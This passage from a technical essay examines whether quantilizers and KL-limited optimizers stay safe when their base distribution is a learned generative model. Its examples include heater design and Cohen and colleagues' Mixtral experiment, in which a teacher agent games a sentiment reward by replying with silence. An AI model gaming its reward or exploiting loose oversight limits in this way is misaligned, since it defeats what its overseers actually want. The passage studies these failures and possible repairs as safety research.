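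The two kinds of error are most dangerous together. Suppose the engineer corrects the heater score by subtracting £100 for every hazard. All hazardous heaters then fall to the bottom of the ranking, including those the model introduced. A 0.1-quantilizer picks a hazardous heater at the following rates.

| | Exact base γ | Learned base γ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Score that counts hazards | 0% | 0% |
| Score that ignores hazards | 1.1% | 11.1% |

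A quantilizer loses most of its protection when the score is faulty and the base distribution is learned, which is the situation in which people would want to use one. The model's error does no damage at q = 0.1 if the score is correct, and a faulty score does only limited damage if the base is exact.

The learned model and the simulator are also likely to make errors on the same designs. Engineers check a simulator against existing products, so its predictions are least reliable for products unlike any of them. If the model mistakenly generates a heater with an unusual shape, the simulator may overrate it for the same reason, since there were no real examples of that shape to train the model or check the simulator.

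## Why generative models propose designs no human would make, and possible repairs

The heater model that goes wrong 1% of the time is imaginary, but there are two reasons to expect real models to behave somewhat like it. First, when a brief is new, the record doesn't determine what engineers would do, so a well-calibrated model must assign some probability to designs they would reject. Second, some design details follow no pattern, so a model can only guess the ones missing from its training data.

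### What a careful imitator can't rule out

Suppose a record holds 10,000 heaters, all for indoor use and all with an overheat switch, and an engineer asks for the first greenhouse heater. The record fits the hypothesis that engineers always include the switch and, equally well, the hypothesis that they include it indoors but omit it in greenhouses. A Bayesian predictor gives each hypothesis an initial weight, then shifts weight towards those that predicted the record well. These two make the same predictions about indoor heaters, so no number of indoor heaters changes their relative weight. If the second started with a thousandth of the first one's weight, it still has a thousandth after 10,000 indoor heaters or ten million. The predictor therefore gives a greenhouse heater without a switch a probability of about 0.1%, even if no engineer would design one.

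Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about programs that optimize a score while staying close to such a predictor in KL divergence. They set the initial weights by a formal version of Occam's razor called Solomonoff induction, in which each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its weight. Their Theorem 1 concerns a predictor trained on the actions of trusted people, at the moment when something happens that has never happened before. From then on, some policy has an expected score as close to the maximum as anyone likes, by the predictor's own estimate of what will follow. The policy's KL divergence from the predictor, over its whole remaining run, is less than the sum in bits of

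- the length of the shortest program that computes the score
- the length of the shortest program that recognizes the new event
- the length of the shortest program for one number, the target score times the probability of the history so far
- a small constant, for the code that searches for a high-scoring policy.

The proof pairs every hypothesis with a twin that behaves identically until the new event and then switches to the high-scoring policy. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, each twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight, and the record can't change that ratio because both predict it equally well. Together the twins hold at least 2^(−Δ) of all the weight, so the predictor gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. With Δ = 20 bits, that factor is about a millionth, and an optimizer can adopt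 the policy with certainty while keeping its KL divergence from the predictor to at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats.

This limit holds however safely the trusted people behaved. More training data hardly helps, because it only makes some of the simple new events familiar. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the millionth brief is unprecedented when it arrives, but describing it as "the millionth brief" takes very few bits. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

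An optimizer with a limit on its total KL divergence from human behavior over a whole run can also imitate people until something new happens, and use its allowed divergence then. A design program can diverge as soon as its user types in a brief that nobody has answered, because that brief is itself the new event.

### How far the theorem applies to design programs

Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis, and no computer can carry it out exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their negative result. They defend Solomonoff induction as an idealization of very careful, open-minded reasoning, and cite an informal argument that neural networks generalize well because they too favour short programs. The theorem is therefore a reason to be suspicious of real models, but it doesn't provide a numerical estimate for any of them.

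The length of the program that computes the score also matters. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that adds up its rewards, which takes a very short program. An engineering score might depend on a simulator that takes a megabyte of code, or 8 million bits. The theorem then allows a KL divergence of several million nats, so it gives no reason to think that a limit of 10 nats would fail. But an optimizer may be able to score well without the simulator. "Leave out every part that makes no heat" is a short rule, and it gets the top score for the invented heaters. The argument is therefore most worrying for products where a crude simplification scores nearly as well as a thorough search.

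A quantilizer is also vulnerable. The proof limits the density ratio at every course of action, so the high-scoring policy also stays within the cap of a quantilizer with q = 2^(−Δ). For a program that outputs a complete design, that quantilizer would score at least as well as the policy. At a mild q, however, a quantilizer keeps rare behaviour rare, whereas a KL limit of the same size may not. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless describe the two approaches as closely related.

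### The experiment with Mixtral

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was then nearly state of the art and is now far behind. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, using Mixtral as its base policy. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. The agent's reward was a small sentiment model's rating of each student line, from 0 for negative to 1 for positive.

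Developers usually apply a fixed KL penalty to each token (word fragment) such an agent produces. Cohen and colleagues couldn't find a penalty that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, a small penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to restrain it prevented it from learning at all. They instead built a hard limit into the network, giving the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

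With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then says nothing either, and the sentiment model rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5 each time. The agent also changed from double to single line spacing, which fits more replies into 256 tokens. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't stay completely silent, but it used nearly all 10 moving towards silence. It used most of them in the first few replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty lines, so staying silent used very little of the limit.

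GPT-3.5-turbo then judged pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimized teacher, with 95% margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
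| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation on the same KL budget halves the average KL divergence per token, but it did not make the agent act more like a human. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who reports KL divergence per token could therefore make a long run look much safer than it is.

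These results come from six agents, three at each budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that collected much less reward. They also don't directly show that the agent was less human than its budget implies. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is their judgement about Mixtral's training data, which nobody measured, and web text does include blank forms and broken transcripts.

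Silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the experiment does not test the claim that near-optimal policies tend to have short descriptions. It does show an optimizer adopting a simple behaviour that its base model rarely produces. Leaving a part out of a heater is simple in much the same way.

Both KL limits are very loose by a quantilizer's standards. A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats to about 1 in 485 million. If the 10-nat agent did nearly as well as its limit allowed, complete silence must have had a probability below 1 in 22,000 under Mixtral, because otherwise the agent could have stayed silent every time without exceeding the limit. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole conversations would then choose silence in fewer than 1 in 2,200 of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence against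 loose KL limits but weak evidence against mild quantilization.

### Details that follow no pattern

A drawing of a heater may identify the thermostat by a supplier's ten-character code. Nothing else in the drawing determines the code, so a model can reliably reproduce only the codes it has seen. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a *calibrated* model in this position invents false details at a predictable rate. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, if a calibrated model gives several outputs the same probability, their true probabilities average to that number.

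Let S be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the record, F the number of true facts, H the number of plausible falsehoods, and n the number of examples. With probability at least 99%,

rate of false outputs ≥ S − (miscalibration) − 300F/H − 7/√n.

The share S estimates how often the next example would contain a fact missing from the record. A calibrated model has to put about that much probability on outputs it has never seen. If it can't distinguish the true unseen outputs from the false, and the false are far more numerous, nearly all of that probability goes to false outputs.

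Suppose 100,000 drawings each contain one thermostat code, and a fifth of them have a code that appears nowhere else. Only a tiny fraction of possible codes are real, so F/H is negligible. A perfectly calibrated model then writes a non-existent code at least 17.8% of the time, even though every code in the drawings is correct.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions, such as the cut-off temperature of a named thermostat, and can reply "I don't know". The new bound again starts from the share of facts that appear once, but one of its correction terms is (35 + 6 log n)/√n. With 100,000 examples that term is 33%, so if 20% of facts appear once, the bound is uninformative until the record has more than about 300,000 examples, and few design records are that large.

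They also explain why ordinary training produces calibrated models. Their measure of miscalibration equals the slope of the log-loss when a developer scales up all the probabilities above a threshold. If the slope isn't zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so training hasn't finished. The errors therefore occur partly because training achieves its objective. A model can avoid them by giving up calibration, for instance by answering "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact.

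### Records of one-off designs

The theorem assumes that the record gives no clue about which unseen outputs are valid, which is false for whole designs. If heaters with gaps of 4 mm and 5 mm both work, one with a gap of 4.5 mm very probably works too. Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts like this. The theorem therefore does not show that almost everything a calibrated model designs is invalid, even for a library of one-off products, where nearly every design appears exactly once and S is close to 100%.

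A relaxed version of the theorem allows some unseen outputs to be up to r times as likely to be valid as the average unseen output, and multiplies the F/H term by r. Suppose one conceivable heater in a billion is valid, but a small variation on a recorded heater is valid 99% of the time. Then r is about a billion, and the bound becomes trivial. The result therefore applies only to the arbitrary parts of a one-off design, such as part codes or the bolt pattern of a particular motor.

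Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the requirement of calibration. They assume, as before, that valid outputs are rare and that the record doesn't indicate which unseen outputs are valid. Then, however large the record, any model that produces outputs outside it almost certainly produces some invalid ones, and on average nearly all of its new outputs are invalid. If the model spreads its probability widely, most of it falls on invalid outputs because those are so numerous. If the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs, the record provides no basis for choosing valid ones.

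Das and Srivastava relaxed the assumption in an experiment. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked human and language-model judges whether each new text could be a review. The share of texts the judges rejected closely tracked the share that were new. But these models choose each word based on at most the six before it, so their new text is often nonsense. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models. A design generator that has learned some physics should do much better on geometry, but perhaps no better on part codes.

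An invalid design is often harmless. A buyer who looks up an invented thermostat code finds no such product and asks the engineer. A real code for the wrong thermostat, such as one that cuts out at 150 °C instead of 90 °C, is much more dangerous because the order goes through. Valid designs can also be harmful, since human engineers sometimes forget an earth wire. The rate of invalid designs still gives a minimum for the total variation distance ε. If 17.8% of a model's heaters have codes that no engineer would write, ε is at least 17.8%. At q = 0.1, the bound (h + ε)/q is then at least 1.78, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

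The automatic checks developers run on design generators have the same limitation. A program can check that no atom in a molecule has too many bonds, that the surfaces of a CAD model close into a solid, or that a structure predictor folds a protein sequence into the intended shape. A design that fails such a check does little damage in a quantilizer, because the scoring program can give it a zero. But a CAD model with the heating wire against the casing can still be a closed solid, in which case it passes the check.

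### Choosing only among recorded designs

The simplest repair is to sample directly from the recorded human designs instead of from a generative model. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) note that a program can always produce valid output by returning random training examples, but they dismiss this as overfitting. The method is more reasonable for a quantilizer. If the record consists of n independent draws from γ, picking at random from its best-scoring fraction q is the same as picking at random from the best k of N draws, with N = n. The expected harm is therefore at most h/q, and the bound needs no correction for using a learned base distribution.

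On a familiar brief, selecting from a record of human designs instead of a generative model lowers the score very little, because the top tenth of a large record scores about as well on average as the top tenth of γ. A perfect generative model would produce different heaters that score no better on average. It would allow a smaller q, since the smallest fraction anyone can select from a record of n designs is 1/n. But a record of 10,000 heaters already permits q = 0.0001, where the harm multiple is 10,000, and few engineers should want a smaller q than that.

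The engineer can also check whether a recorded design has ever been recalled. The model has an advantage mainly when there are few or no recorded designs to choose from, as with the nursery heater brief.

### Pessimistic imitation

Another approach keeps the model but makes it underestimate the probability of each action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help. The following figures for heater casings are invented.

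| Casing | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Aluminium | 30% | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| Plastic | 0% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 15% |

If one of the three models is exactly right, no figure in the last column is above the true probability. So if engineers never use plastic, the program will never propose it, although two of the models would. The greenhouse problem disappears for the same reason. If engineers always fit the switch under even one plausible hypothesis, the program never omits it.

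Call the missing probability a. Rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1 multiplies each by 1/(1 − a), so no design becomes more than 1/(1 − a) times as likely as under γ. The harm bound for a quantilizer that starts from them is therefore

h/(q(1 − a)).

With the heaters' base harm rate of 0.2% and q = 0.1, the bound is 2.4% when a is 15% and 4% when a is 50%. Unlike the total variation bound, this bound needs no limit on how much harm a single design can do.

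An engineer can also keep the original bound h/q by selecting less strictly, from the top q/(1 − a) of the rescaled distribution. With a at 50%, a 0.1-quantilizer becomes a 0.2-quantilizer. If a is above 1 − q, the required fraction exceeds 1, and the program has to hand some briefs to the engineer. At a = 95% and q = 0.1, it would hand over half the briefs. The engineer's designs then add harm, which may be higher than usual if the program hands over the hardest briefs.

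Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the true model of the person is among the imitator's hypotheses. The imitator ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's initial weight, the chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most δ. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over unlimited time, so requests eventually become rare, though possibly slowly.

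In a toy example, the imitator learns from a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. It starts with about half a million possible models of the travel agent, and a client quits if there is clear evidence that the choices don't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a restaurant in about three-eighths of the steps, so the travel agent handled roughly 4% of requests. This result is encouraging, but the problem is small and the true model is guaranteed to be among the starting models.

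Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose this imitator as the base for KL-limited agents. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is within the same KL divergence of the person. They ran no experiment because they had no practical way to compute the imitator for a large problem. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

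Disagreement also accumulates over a long design. If a program designs a heater in 500 steps and 1% of the probability is missing at each step, it finishes without help only 0.7% of the time. Rescaling would raise the harm bound about 150-fold. Letting an engineer answer the questions as they arise, about five per heater, would be more sensible.

Developers would also have to stop penalizing programs that ask. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. They propose stating a confidence level t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the credit for a right one. Under similar grading, a design program would score higher by leaving a thermostat code blank than by inventing one.

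### Agreement among several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that developers can run with existing models. The program has k models. In each round it picks one at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

If R rounds pass without an acceptance, the algorithm returns nothing. With s = 1, the chance that any one round returns a given design equals the lowest probability that any model gives that design, as in the table of casings.

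The average of the s lowest probabilities can't exceed the average over the s safest models. The expected harm is therefore at most the average harm rate of those s models in each round, and at most R times that rate over R rounds. This holds without anyone knowing which models are safe, but s of them do have to be safe, and models trained on the same drawings may share the same errors. If all ten models assign 1% probability to the same hazardous heater, consensus doesn't remove it.

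*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) calls this control over risk partial, and proposes a variant that always returns an answer after a limited number of rejections. It also tries to identify unsafe models and exclude them. Always getting an answer seems unlikely to be an improvement for engineering, because repeated rejections are a useful warning that the models disagree about the brief.

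Another remedy is to make the score pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), language models trained on a pessimistic score did better without a KL penalty than with one, and moved far from the base model. This may work well when the score is a poor estimate of what it is meant to measure. It can't help with hidden harm, because a pessimistic estimate of heat output won't reveal a missing switch. Moving far from the base also gives up the protection it provided.

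### Training with a validity checker

Hanneke and colleagues give the training program a checker that labels any proposed output as valid or invalid. The program looks for a model that almost never produces invalid outputs and fits the human examples nearly as well as the best candidate model whose outputs are all valid. For mathematical formulas, the checker could be the typesetting software, which fails on mismatched brackets.

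The number of checks needed depends on what kind of model the program may return. If the model has to come from the original family of candidates, the number can grow exponentially with the number of features, because each check may rule out only one of an enormous number of possibilities. In the printed proof, the minimum is about 50 checks for 1,000 features and more than five billion for 5,000. If the program may return a model from outside the family, a polynomial number is enough. For example, the normal curve that put 4.2% of heater gaps below 4 mm can be cut off at 4 mm. The resulting model avoids those gaps completely, which no normal curve can do, so it is outside the family of normal curves.

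Suppose a checker removes nine-tenths of the invented heaters from the model in which they make up 1% of designs. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm falls from 11.1% to 2.1%, compared with 1.1% for an exact base. At q = 0.01, it falls from 100% to about 20%, which is still twice the figure for an exact base.

A checker has to recognize either the harm or the departure from human practice. If engineers can detect the harm automatically, they can include it in the score. It may be easier to ask an experienced reviewer whether a competent engineer would ever draw this heater, because the reviewer can often see that something is odd without knowing what would go wrong. The answer helps with the model's errors but doesn't change h, since the reviewer will approve the mistakes that engineers commonly make.

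By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of a model's designs are invalid takes about 3,000 reviews without a single rejection. At an hour each, these would take one person about a year and a half. Reviewing only designs that the quantilizer has selected takes much less time. Showing that at most 1% of those are invalid takes about 300 reviews, again with no rejections, and directly measures the errors that matter. The result holds only for the score, the q and the mix of briefs that the engineer tested.

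### Human review of the selected design

Most companies would have an engineer review the chosen design anyway. Suppose the reviewer rejects 90% of hazardous heaters and 5% of safe ones, and the program submits new draws until one passes. With the contaminated model at q = 0.1, review cuts the share of hazardous heaters from 11.1% to 1.3%, which is close to what an exact base would give without review.

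At q = 0.01, the same review doesn't reduce the risk. Every heater the program submits is an invented, hazardous one, so the one that finally passes, after ten submissions on average, is hazardous too. If the company instead allows only one submission and builds an existing heater when the reviewer rejects it, the risk is about 10%.

The rejection rate is therefore worth recording, because a high rate gives the reviewer good reason to distrust the designs that pass. The rate is about 14% at q = 0.1 and 90% at q = 0.01. It gives no warning of a hazard the reviewer can't recognize. A reviewer who had never heard of the cancer linked to textured implants would have approved all of them, whether a person or a program had designed them.
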